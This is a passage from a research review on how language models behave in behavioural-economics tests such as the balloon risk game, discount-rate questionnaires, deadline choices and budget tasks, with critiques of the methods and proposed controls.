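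Ordinary chat training had smaller effects in the same direction. With neutral wording, the two chat models tested by Wang and colleagues scored 2 and 4 points lower on the questionnaire than their base models, and all four models were in the "average" band. Huang and colleagues compared three pairs of Qwen models and found that the chat version made lower offers in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same offers in 18 and higher offers in 5. Judging by its name, one of the three base models may already have had chat training, which would hide some of the effect.

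Chat training didn't generally push the Qwen models to extremes. At temperature 0, the base models' offers followed a mathematical limit in 17 of 42 cases, compared with 8 for the chat models. But the broad pattern of responses stayed the same in 30 of the 42 cases. Chat training lowered the offers more reliably than it changed how the models responded to new conditions.

In the balloon game, the LLaMA-2-70 base and chat models went to opposite extremes. Greedy decoding could explain the difference. If chat training moved the probability of "inflate" from just above 0.5 to just below it, or the other way, the number of pumps would go from one extreme to the other. The published results don't include the token probabilities needed to check this.

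### Reasoning before answering

It is still unknown whether a model that reasons first would avoid the extremes in the balloon game. Coda-Forno and colleagues let models reason for up to 300 tokens in two other games, but some models ignored the word limits and some produced chaotic text, which made the method hard to automate for the whole benchmark.

Reasoning could help only if the model saw the number of pumps so far or stated a planned number at the start. If the text before each pump were identical, a greedily decoded reasoning model would write the same reasoning and reach the same answer every time, so it would still pump zero times or until the balloon burst.

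The evidence from other tests is mixed. In the questionnaire study, the DeepSeek reasoning model reacted much less to aggressive and cautious wording than the Llama chat model did. Wang and colleagues' best-fitting formula also predicted 60% of its choices between pairs of lotteries, compared with 94% for the Llama chat model. Its weak reaction to wording could mean that it was steadier, or that it answered somewhat haphazardly.

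Models don't always need to write out their reasoning to find an average payoff. When Huang and colleagues limited the St. Petersburg game to 20 flips, the average payoff became $21. The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, and most models had their reasoning mode turned off, but at temperature 0.7 the researchers classified 26 of the 28 models as offering $21. The puzzle is famous, so the calculation may have been in the models' training data. The balloon prompt doesn't state the odds, so a model can't calculate the answer in the same way.

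### Controls for a fairer balloon test

An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the game at a time.

| Change to the game | Result to look for | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels and order of "inflate" and "stop" | A model that never pumped now never stops | Response bias |
| Record the probability of "inflate" before each pump | The probability is always close to 50% | Greedy decoding exaggerates a slight preference |
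| Show the number of pumps so far | The model starts to stop partway | The original prompt left out necessary information |
| Remove "without popping the balloon" | A model that never pumped starts to pump | The model followed the phrase literally |
| Start each balloon without the record of earlier ones | The model leaves the extreme | The model was repeating a pattern |
| State the burst odds | The model stops near the best number | The model had trouble learning the odds, not using them |

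Every version of the game should include the label swap, because response bias could otherwise hide the effect of the other changes. Sampled answers are a reasonable substitute when a company doesn't release token probabilities, but they require many repeated runs.

Stating the odds could bias the answers, because many models in the St. Petersburg game offered whatever limit the prompt contained. Saying that a balloon always bursts by pump 128 might lead models to answer 128. The experimenter could tell some models the maximum and others the chance that the next pump will burst the balloon. Both versions describe the same game, so a large difference in pumping would have to come from the wording.

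The burst rates should vary too, because a model may have read that 64 is the best number of pumps in the standard game and could repeat it without using the odds. For balloons with maximums of 20, 50 and 90 pumps, the best numbers would be 10, 25 and 45, which a model is less likely to have memorised.

It would also help to include a balloon with no uncertainty, such as one that always survives 20 pumps and always bursts on the 21st. The best plan is to pump 20 times and stop. If a model is given these rules and the current pump count but still never pumps or never stops, a poor grasp of risk can't be the reason.

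## Discount rates measured by questionnaire: from very impatient to very patient

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from delay questions. Two early studies found language models more impatient than people. Coda-Forno and colleagues found in *CogBench* that some models were short-sighted and others far-sighted. By 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues had reported models several times more patient than people. The models changed over those years, but so did the sums, the delays and the human results used for comparison. These differences in method explain a good part of the disagreement.

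### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The tokens were an imaginary currency, so the amounts could be the same in all 22 languages. The larger reward came 1 to 36 months after the smaller one and implied interest of 5% to 200% a year. When the extra wait was a year, the larger reward was between 1,050 and 3,000 tokens. Neither reward was immediate, which kept present bias out of the results.

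The researchers sampled the answers at temperature 1 and listed the earlier reward first in half of the prompts. They also wrote the model's opening reply themselves, making it agree to take part, because the models sometimes answered that an AI has no preferences.

GPT-3.5 chose to wait 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed across interest rates from 5% to 200%. A bias towards the first option can't explain this, since always choosing the first option would have meant waiting half the time. When both rewards arrived at the same time, GPT-3.5's choices did depend on their size. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, in which the earlier reward is preferred and size matters only when the dates are equal. No discount rate can describe such choices, because raising the later reward didn't make waiting more likely.

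GPT-4 waited even less often, 16% of the time, but it did respond to the interest rate, so the researchers could estimate how steeply it discounted. They used exponential discounting with a yearly rate δ, which divides a reward's value by 1 + δ for each year of waiting. They also allowed for inconsistent answers. If V₁ is the value of the earlier reward and V₂ the value of the later one, the model takes the earlier one with probability

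P = V₁^(1/μ) / (V₁^(1/μ) + V₂^(1/μ))

When μ is close to zero, the model always takes the more valuable reward, and when μ is very large, it chooses almost at random. The fitted δ and μ are the values that make GPT-4's actual answers most probable.

GPT-4's discount rate, δ, was above 1 in every language, so a reward lost more than half its value with each year of waiting. In English, with US dollars instead of tokens, δ was 1.19. At that rate, $500 now is worth as much as $1,094 in a year. The human studies that Goli and Singh cite all gave rates below 1, and those that used dollars gave 0.04 to 0.3.

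The language of the prompt made a large difference. GPT-4 chose to wait 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. Goli and Singh looked at grammar because some economists have found that people save more if their language doesn't require a future tense. German speakers, for example, can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow". The 95% interval for GPT-4's δ was 1.72 to 1.95 in languages that don't require a future tense and 1.95 to 2.21 in languages that do.

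That is only weak evidence for the theory, because languages differ in many other ways, including what people write in them about money, and GPT itself translated the prompts. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its thinking before it chose, the ranking of the languages changed a lot and the intervals for the two groups overlapped (1.21 to 1.37 and 1.30 to 1.47).

Having GPT-4 explain before choosing had a bigger effect than grammar. It chose to wait 34.5% of the time, up from 16%, and became more responsive to the interest rate. It still discounted more steeply than the people in the comparison studies.

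### Delays of up to 50 years

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) started with nine models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro and three sizes of LLaMA-2. They fixed the later reward at $1,000 and varied the delay from one month to 50 years and the immediate sum from $0 to $1,000. They asked each question 100 times at temperature 1. For each delay, they looked for the immediate sum at which the model chose to wait half the time, then fitted a hyperbolic curve to those sums.

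The researchers analysed only models that passed a competence test. A model had to prefer some money to none, and the immediate sum it would accept instead of a later payment had to fall as the delay grew. The models that passed all discounted more steeply than people had in an earlier experiment with the same design.

Ross and colleagues also describe this behaviour as "much more irrational than rational", which is harder to justify. They acknowledge that there is no agreed rational discount rate, since it depends on things like interest rates. With delays this long, even a modest interest rate implies steep discounting. At 5% a year, $87 invested now grows to about $1,000 in 50 years, so someone who takes $100 today over $1,000 in 50 years may be choosing rationally. The comparison with people doesn't have this problem, because the models and the people faced the same delays.

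### The *CogBench* delay questions

Coda-Forno and colleagues used a shorter questionnaire, taken from a large international survey of people. It has three main sets of questions. The first is about receiving $500 now or a larger sum in 12 months, the second about receiving $5,000, and the third about paying $500. Each set contains five questions, but the respondent sees at most three, depending on earlier answers. Four further questions test for inconsistencies such as present bias.

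Each main set contributes 0 to 5 points and each extra question 0 or 1. Total scores range from 0, for a respondent who always chooses the later option, to 19, for one who always chooses the sooner option. The questions are fixed and decoding was greedy, so the researchers ran the questionnaire once per model.

Google's text-bison and the base model LLaMA-2-70 were impatient. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Claude and LLaMA-2-70-chat were much more patient, and GPT-4 was about as patient as people are. The base and chat versions of LLaMA-2-70 therefore differed in patience as well as in the balloon game.

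The questionnaire results are weaker evidence than the balloon results, because each model's score rests on 10 to 13 answers rather than 300 balloons. A slight preference on the first question of a set also determines which questions come next. In the published examples for the three main sets, the sooner option is always option 1, so response bias could produce the whole gap between the two LLaMA models, though nobody has checked whether it did.

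The published description also has two oddities. First, after a refusal to wait for $5,500, the example goes on to offer $5,100 and then $5,050, which anyone who turned down $5,500 would also turn down. The answers shown may be placeholders, as they may be in the balloon example. Second, a patient person would rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year, yet the scoring rule as described counts every choice of the sooner option as impatience. If the researchers applied the rule literally to payments, patience would raise the score on one set and lower it on the other two.

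### Curves for GPT-4o and its contemporaries

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the shape of the discount curve as well as its steepness. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months.

At each delay, a model should rarely choose the later sum when it is small and almost always choose it when it is large. The researchers fitted a logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, to the model's choices. The curve crosses one half at the indifference point, the later sum that the model chooses as often as $1,000 now. If that sum were $1,500 at 12 months, money due in 12 months would be worth 1,000/1,500, or 67%, of its face value. Repeating this for every delay gives a discount curve without assuming its shape.

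Mazeika and colleagues then fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to each curve. For GPT-4o, the hyperbola fitted closely and the exponential poorly. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, tended to fit the hyperbola better and the exponential worse. This trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because the main analysis leaves out the others.

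The researchers conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish this. A hyperbola falls more slowly than an exponential at long delays. If both reach one half at 12 months, the hyperbola is at 17% at 60 months and the exponential is at 3%. But a hyperbola can still be steep. With a k of 0.013 per day, money due in 60 months is worth 4% of face value, compared with 78% under an exponential with a 5% yearly rate.

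A model could also produce a good hyperbolic fit by applying simple interest, without human-like impatience. Rearranging V = A/(1 + kD) gives A = V(1 + kD), the formula for simple interest. A model that demanded the same extra sum for each month of waiting would produce a perfect hyperbola, and one that compounded the interest would produce an exponential. Mazeika and colleagues' fits therefore can't distinguish a preference for early rewards from a rule of thumb about interest.

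### Models from 2024 and 2025

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Their patience questions offer $100 now or a larger sum after one month to five years, with implied interest of 1% to 20% a year. Besides patience, they score how consistent the choices are and how well the model does when the task has a single stated goal and therefore a right answer. They argue that a patience score means little without both of these other scores, and that Ross and colleagues' competence test was closer to a consistency check.

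Newer models generally did better on both scores, and most recent ones scored high. Fish and colleagues also repeated the patience test with 36 versions of the prompt, and the patience score changed little. (In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), by contrast, most models' choices lacked the regular pattern that discounting should produce.)

A model's patience can vary with the prompt even if its choices are stable when a question is reworded. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far prompts that encouraged a focus on the future or the present could shift a model's choices. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt was future-oriented, but only partly adapted their choices to details about who was choosing and where that person lived. These results are compatible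 with stability under rewording because changing the character who makes the choice is different from rephrasing the same question.

### The 27-item questionnaire

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the Monetary Choice Questionnaire to Claude, Gemini and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The discount rate, k, was 0.0016 per day for Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, and 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B. It was 0.013 for the human comparison group, which came from an earlier study of heroin users.

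The match between three different models is less remarkable than it looks, because the scoring method can return only certain values and can give the same k to models with somewhat different answers. Each estimate also rests on only 27 choices. For Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, the estimated k agreed with 25 of them (93%).

The Qwen models answered under greedy decoding, and their instructions described them as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. Someone in that position can comfortably wait for money, so the description may have made the models look more patient than they would have without it.

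A second description tested whether the models could imitate an impatient group. It described a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was now in outpatient treatment. This raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, from 0.0025 to 0.0041 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 in Qwen3-8B. In the human study, heroin users had a k of 0.025, about twice that of the comparison group. The models reproduced the direction and rough size of this difference, but even with the heroin-user description, their answers were far more patient than those of the human comparison group.

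### Searching for the switching point

The researchers then tried a more direct method. For each of the 27 questions, they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range still in play, located the amount at which the model switched between waiting and taking the money now. They tried later sums of up to 20 times the immediate one. Each switching point gives its own discount rate:

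k = (later sum/immediate sum − 1)/delay in days

They did this with one-word answers and again with up to 200 tokens of written reasoning before the answer.

| Model and description | k from the questionnaire | Switching points found (one-word answers) | Median k | Switching points found (written reasoning) | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, stable job | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
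| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 3 of 27 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, stable job | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 13 of 27 | 0.012 |

The first row is the most informative because the search found a switching point for almost every question. With the same description and one-word answers, the same model had a k of 0.0025 by one method and a median k of 0.018 by the other. It was five times as patient as the human comparison group by the first method, but less patient than that group by the second.

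Written reasoning had opposite effects on the two models. Qwen3-4B began to repeat stock phrases about "immediate access" and "liquidity", and took the immediate money on most questions, however large the later sum. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, which implies a k of at least 2.7 per day, about 200 times the human figure. Qwen3-8B weighed the two options more evenly and had more switching points when it reasoned. Playing a heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often explaining that patience would help its recovery. It may have drawn on advice for people with an addiction, which recommends self-control, rather than on how they tend to choose.

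The written reasons don't always explain the answer. With the heroin description, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925. In both cases, its response gave almost the same argument for taking the money now.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switching point as extreme impatience. That fits Qwen3-4B's refusals, but probably not Qwen3-8B's one-word answers. A k of 0.0016 means that Qwen3-8B chose to wait on most of the original questions, and a model that would wait for the original sum is unlikely to refuse to wait for 20 times the immediate sum. On many of the 19 questions with no switching point, Qwen3-8B may have been willing to wait for any sum the search offered. It did something similar with the heroin description and written reasoning, when it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today. The medians for Qwen3-8B leave out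 all questions with no switching point, so they are a poor measure of how patient it was overall.

### How one model can look both patient and impatient

A model with a k of 0.0016, the figure for Claude and Gemini, should value $500 now as much as $792 in a year, because 1 + kD is 1.584 for a delay of 365 days. One of the *CogBench* questions offers $500 now or $600 in 12 months. The model should take the $500, since the $600 is worth only $379 to it today, and it should refuse $550 in 12 months as well. A model that looks eight times as patient as people on the 27-item questionnaire should therefore look short-sighted on the *CogBench* questions about receiving money.

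Converting the other measurements to the same terms shows how much depends on the comparison group.

| Who and how measured | Reported rate | Sum in a year worth as much as $500 now |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dollar studies cited by Goli and Singh | 4–30% a year | $520–$650 |
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, 27-item questionnaire | k = 0.0016 | $792 |
| Qwen3-4B, 27-item questionnaire | k = 0.0025 | $956 |
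| GPT-4 in English, with dollars | 119% a year | $1,094 |
| Human comparison group, 27-item questionnaire | k = 0.013 | $2,873 |
| Qwen3-4B, median switching point | k = 0.018 | $3,785 |

Goli and Singh found GPT-4 much less patient than people, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues found Claude much more patient than people. The two studies used different groups of people, and by their figures those groups differ more in patience than GPT-4 and Claude do. If the researchers had swapped comparison groups, GPT-4 would have looked more patient than people and Claude less patient.

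The figure of $2,873 shouldn't be taken literally, because it takes a k measured with the questionnaire's small sums and short delays and applies it far outside that range, to $500 over a year. People also discount small sums more steeply than large ones, which is one reason a questionnaire about small sums gives them a high k. The same caution applies to the models. Claude might well accept $600 in a year, in which case a single k wouldn't describe its choices.

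A score based on how often a model waits also depends partly on the interest rates that the researchers chose. The 27-item questionnaire offers simple interest of about 6% to more than 9,000% a year. The published *CogBench* questions about receiving money offer roughly 1% to 20%, as do the questions in *EconEvals*, and Goli and Singh's questions offer 5% to 200%. Someone who demands 58% a year (a k of 0.0016) would wait on most of the 27 questions, but on none of the *EconEvals* questions or these *CogBench* questions.

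The length of the delay has a less obvious effect. A k fitted to short delays can differ from a k fitted to long ones even when the model applies the same rule to both. If a model always applies 5% compound interest, its choices imply a k of 0.00014 per day over one year but 0.00057 over 50 years, about four times as much. This model would therefore get a different k from Ross and colleagues' 50-year questions than from the 27-item questionnaire, even if it answered both consistently.

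Differences between model generations probably explain some of the disagreement too. GPT-3.5's indifference to the size of the reward was a basic failure, and Fish and colleagues found that consistency improved in later models. In a test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, only leading proprietary models reliably took a deadline into account. But model generation can't explain all of the disagreement. In Goli and Singh's experiment, GPT-4 discounted much more steeply than people did, while in *CogBench* it discounted about as steeply as people. Claude and text-davinci-003 were already patient in *CogBench*, at a time when GPT-4 looked very impatient on other questions. None of these studies gave the same questionnaire to models from 2023 and 2026, which would be the simplest way to measure how much has changed.

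A model may also be treating the question as a finance problem. Someone who could earn 5% a year on savings should choose the later payment on all 27 questions, even "$54 today or $55 in 117 days", because $54 in savings would grow to only $54.85 in that time. Claude and Gemini did not always wait, so they can't have been applying only an ordinary savings rate. They may also have allowed for risk. GPT-4's explanations of its choices to Goli and Singh mentioned investment opportunities, urgent needs and uncertainty, with more about uncertainty as the delay grew, although the questions gave no reason to doubt that the money would arrive.

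In Mazyaki and colleagues' study, one chatbot wrote that it had estimated a typical human discount rate and used it to decide where to switch between the earlier and later rewards. If that explanation is accurate, its answers reflect its estimate of human impatience rather than any impatience of its own.

Researchers could test whether a model reasons from interest rates by guaranteeing the later payment and stating the rate that savings accounts pay. A model that reasons this way should require $525 in a year to give up $500 now if the stated rate is 5%, and $600 if it is 20%. If the sum it requires does not change with the rate, the model must be choosing on some other basis.

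## Whether a model's choices over time form a consistent pattern

A single discount rate can describe a model only if its choices follow a regular pattern, and Qwen3-4B's did not. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for its switching point on each of the 27 questions, the median discount rate, k, was 0.018 per day, but the largest was 0.657. $100 due in a week is worth about $89 now at the median rate and about $18 at the largest. Some spread is normal, but no single k comes close to fitting both answers.

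### Minimum tests of consistency

A consistent model, however patient, should never become less willing to wait when the later sum rises, or more willing when the delay lengthens. Checks of these two rules are called monotonicity tests. Swapping the order of the options or changing their labels should make no difference either. If the software samples the answers, individual choices can vary, but the probability of waiting should still follow all these rules.

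Some common methods can't detect inconsistent choices. A binary search, for example, assumes there is only one switching point. If a model would wait for $50 and $70 but not for $60, the search would still return one switching point and a k. Qwen3-4B's 26 switching points out of 27 therefore don't show that it passes the money test.

Balancing the order of the options can also hide a problem. If the later sum comes first in half of the prompts, a model that always picks the first option will choose the later sum half the time. On average it looks indifferent between the two sums, although neither sum affects its choices.

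Fish and colleagues calculate an implied interest rate only if a model's choices are consistent enough. In their test with a right answer, the prompt states an interest rate from 1% to 20%, and the later sums are close to the amount that would make the two options worth the same.

### How choices change with the sum and the delay

*Sparks of Rationality* tested the direction of the responses in small and medium-sized open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. In one set of questions, the model chose between a smaller sum today and about $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days. For the $25 reward, the smaller sums ran from $11 to $24. A second set combined seven pairs of sums, from $6 versus $7 up to $40 versus $57, with six pairs of dates. In three of the six pairs of dates, even the earlier payment was two or four weeks away.

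The order of the options was random, and the prompt told the model to weigh the payoff of waiting against the time. The researchers then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d·d + b_p·r)

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, d is the extra delay and r is the premium for waiting, which is 0.25 for a choice between $20 and $25. A model that passes both monotonicity tests should have a positive b_p, because a larger premium makes waiting more attractive, and a negative b_d, because a longer delay makes it less attractive.

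The model is equally likely to choose either option when the sum in brackets is zero, which gives

r = −(b₀ + b_d·d)/b_p

With the expected signs, this line slopes upwards, so a longer delay requires a larger premium. For someone who discounts hyperbolically and could have the smaller sum today, the line is r = kd, which starts at zero and has a slope equal to the discount rate, k.

Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, even with thinking switched on. Most of the other models, including several that reasoned before answering, also lacked the expected pattern of requiring more compensation for longer delays. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which showed this pattern with thinking on or off, although it discounted only weakly over short delays.

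Switching thinking on or off changed the premiums that Qwen3-8B required, so even this model had two discount schedules.

Thinking did help with consistency in general. The models that reasoned first did better on a set of tests, one of which asked them to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, with the options presented in both orders. But a model can make the same choice in both orders and still respond to delay in the wrong direction.

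The fitted lines test monotonicity only indirectly. In the first set of questions, the researchers rotated the delays through the list of sums instead of pairing every sum with every delay, so the sum and the delay often changed together. The second set allows cleaner comparisons, but its delays differ by only a few weeks. A downward slope is good evidence that something is wrong with a model's choices, but not that the model would prefer a longer delay in every direct comparison. The results also do not cover the leading proprietary models.

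### A deadline that only one option can meet

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a test in which patience doesn't matter. They asked 30 models to choose between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also set a deadline for the money. If the deadline is two years away, the ten-year option can't pay in time, so the right choice is the $20,000.

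Each model answered 960 prompts, which covered every combination of ten time conditions (nine deadlines and no deadline), three later sums, eight ways of framing the decision, two label styles and two orders. The main score uses only the 288 prompts with deadlines of one, two or five years. The six-month deadline also rules out the ten-year option, but the researchers excluded it from the score because a model could answer correctly just by matching the deadline to the identical payment date. The table shows the share of choices for the ten-year option and omits the one-month and three-month deadlines, which neither option can meet.

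| Deadline | Options that pay in time | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 6 months | $20,000 only | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | $20,000 only | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | $20,000 only | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | $20,000 only | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
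| 20 years | Both | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | Both | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without thinking, chose the impossible option 47–53% of the time with deadlines of one to five years. It almost always chose whichever option came first. It gave the same answer in both orders in only 0–6% of pairs, whereas random choice would do so in half of them. The size of the later sum and the style of label made almost no difference.

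The original Qwen3-4B, with thinking switched off, made a different mistake. As the deadline moved from one year to five, it chose the ten-year option more and more often, although that option would still pay out too late. It seems to have treated a longer deadline as a reason to favour the longer investment, regardless of whether it would pay in time. It chose correctly only 24% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

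Only leading proprietary models scored 95–100%: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. Most of the open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeeded by using a simple cutoff, choosing the $20,000 for any deadline under ten years, rather than by working out which payment would arrive in time. But a model that checked the dates would make the same choices, because the later payment always arrived after exactly ten years. Moving the later payment to three or 15 years would distinguish between the two explanations.

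With deadlines of 20 and 50 years, the smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, began to choose based on the order of the options. Both options pay out before those deadlines, so neither choice is wrong, but the order shouldn't matter. With no deadline, Haiku chose the ten-year option every time when it came second and 23% of the time when it came first. The figures were 94% and 17% for Sonnet, and 96% and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, which was much steadier. The two smaller models apparently had a reliable rule when the deadline settled the question but no stable preference otherwise.

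The prompts with no deadline also test whether models choose the later option more often when it pays more, as they should. GPT-5.4 did, choosing the ten-year option 62.5% of the time when it paid $100,000 and every time when it paid more. Opus's rate rose from 81% to 100%. The two Qwen models chose the later option at least 94% of the time at every sum, so their rates had little room to rise. A proper test would need some less generous offers, because even $100,000 is equivalent to a return of about 18% a year on the $20,000.

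The Qwen answers also fit badly with the questionnaire results. Qwen3-4B's k on the questionnaire was 0.0025, which makes $20,000 in six months worth about $13,700 now and $100,000 in ten years worth about $9,900. A model with that k should take the $20,000, but both versions nearly always chose the $100,000. The questionnaire used much smaller sums and much shorter delays, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the k doesn't predict choices outside that range.

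### Telling a model to be patient

A model that connects patience with waiting should become more willing to wait when told to be "future-oriented" and less willing when told to be "present-oriented". Mazyaki and colleagues tested this with 12 models. They listed eight questions, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model had to give the number of the first question at which it would choose to wait.

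The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor, which is the value of a payment as a fraction of its value if paid three weeks earlier. A model that followed both instructions as fully as the scale allowed would have a gap of 0.33 between its two averages. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini came close. Both also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told they were living through a disaster.

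Several models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply, not less, when told to be future-oriented. GPT-4o's answers to the same question varied widely, so its shift may be noise rather than a systematic misunderstanding. Grok-3 and Gemma, by contrast, gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the instruction.

The list is a crude measure of patience. Waiting at question 2 means giving up 19 cents now for 20 cents three weeks later, a return of about 5%, or more than 140% a year. Anyone who compares the offer with a savings account should wait from question 2 onwards, so a fairly patient model and an extremely patient one would give the same answer. Because the model gives a single number, the list also can't show whether it would switch back and forth if it answered the questions separately.

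Even a single switch point wasn't always stable. A DeepSeek chatbot's stated switch point moved from question 7 to question 5, and Qwen3's moved from question 5 to question 4. DeepSeek's change meant accepting a 25% return for a three-week wait after first turning down 33%.

### GPT-3.5's budget choices

An earlier experiment, reported in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), had much more favourable results. The researchers had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between a payment today and a payment in a month. The exchange rates changed from round to round, so a point was sometimes worth more today and sometimes worth more in a month. They did 100 runs of 25 rounds each.

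Researchers checked whether the choices in a run could all come from one stable set of preferences. Suppose a player has 100 points to spend in each round, and a point buys either $1 today or $2 in a month. The player chooses $80 today and $40 in a month. The rates then reverse, and the player chooses $40 today and $80 in a month. These choices contradict each other because in each round the player could have bought the other round's combination for 80 points and had 20 points left to buy more.

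The consistency score measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest fraction of the budget at which they disappear, which is 0.80 in this example. A score of 1 normally means that there are no contradictions. GPT-3.5's choices over time had none in 89 of 100 runs, and its average score was 0.997, compared with 0.985 for people who did the same task. Avoiding contradictions was unlikely to happen by chance, because 99.9% of simulated players who chose at random contradicted themselves.

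GPT-3.5 also bought more of whichever payment was cheaper. The correlation between relative price and relative amount was −0.966, compared with −0.788 for people. A correlation of −1 would mean that the relative amount always fell when the relative price rose.

These results depended heavily on how the choices were presented. The original prompt stated how much money one point would buy. When Chen and colleagues instead stated how many points one unit of money would cost, with the budgets unchanged, the average score fell to 0.884 and the price correlation to −0.116. When the model chose from a list of 11 combinations, the score was 0.908 and the correlation −0.497. People's scores fell too, but by less. Raising the temperature made little difference.

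Chen and colleagues suggest that when the format was unfamiliar, GPT-3.5 used habits picked up from text, such as splitting things equally or choosing the first or last option. Equal splitting can't be the whole explanation, because a player who always spends 50 points on each payment never contradicts themselves and scores 1. GPT-3.5 scored lower, so it wasn't following any one rule reliably.

### How a model can be both consistent and unstable

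The high score is compatible with the failures elsewhere because the budget task doesn't test whether a model understands delay. A model could ignore the dates completely and still get a perfect score. The later payment always came after one month, so the results don't show how GPT-3.5 would have responded to a longer wait.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same task with different pairs of goods and estimated how much weight it put on one good in each pair. It put a weight of 0.504 on money today rather than money in a month, 0.501 on meat rather than tomatoes, and 0.512 on its own payment rather than a stranger's. For people, the weights were 0.513, 0.583 and 0.735. GPT-3.5 seems to have divided the points in much the same way whatever they bought, which would make its choices very consistent without revealing a distinct attitude to time.

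In Goli and Singh's experiment, by contrast, GPT-3.5's choices hardly changed with the interest rate, so its consistency depended on how the question was asked.

Later models also do well on budget tasks. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average scores of 0.953 to 1.000 for versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, but these scores are for choices about risk and sharing, not time. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalising models in training when their score falls below 1. A model could avoid that penalty by always splitting its points equally, so this training would also need tests in which the delay changes.

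Close choices are another source of instability. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and almost always rejected ones that were clearly worse. But changing an option's position or adding a clearly worse third option changed how strongly a model favoured each of the main options. These shifts affected the final choice only when the two main options were nearly tied. Under greedy decoding, a model's choices could therefore look completely dependent on order when two options are close, even if the same model looks perfectly stable when one is well ahead.

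Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's answers to the deadline test fit this description. The model gave the same answer in both orders at least 92% of the time when there was no deadline or when the deadline matched one of the payment dates. With deadlines of one to five years, where the larger sum favours one option and the deadline favours the other, its answers depended mainly on the order of the options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the model as "positionally polarized" and not uncertain, but if they always took its most probable answer, the results would look the same if the two answers were almost equally probable. The probabilities of the two answers would distinguish between these explanations.

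## Gambles with stated odds and gambles learned from experience

In the balloon game, a player has to work out hidden odds from past balloons and decide when to stop on each new one. Researchers can remove the guesswork by stating the odds, and the stopping problem by offering a single choice between two gambles. With both changes, recent models don't get stuck at either extreme. But in games where the player decides when to stop, some models bet until they have nothing left, even when the prompt gives the odds.

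### A single choice with stated odds

*Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* (Cohen, Littor and colleagues, 2026) measures how much extra reward a model requires before it favours the riskier of two options. The model plays an incident commander with limited resources who chooses between two rescues. The safer rescue has a 60% chance of saving 40 people, and the riskier one has a 40% chance of saving N people. The safer rescue saves 24 people on average and the riskier one saves 0.4N, so the averages are equal when N is 60. A model is risk-averse if it switches to the riskier rescue only at an N above 60, and risk-seeking if it switches at an N below 60.

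The researchers tested eight models from four companies in early 2026. They expected some models to refuse a life-or-death choice, so they asked each model to divide seven priority points between the rescues. Seven is odd, so every answer favours one rescue. They asked each question 50 times at temperature 1 and used the average division as the model's preference at that N.

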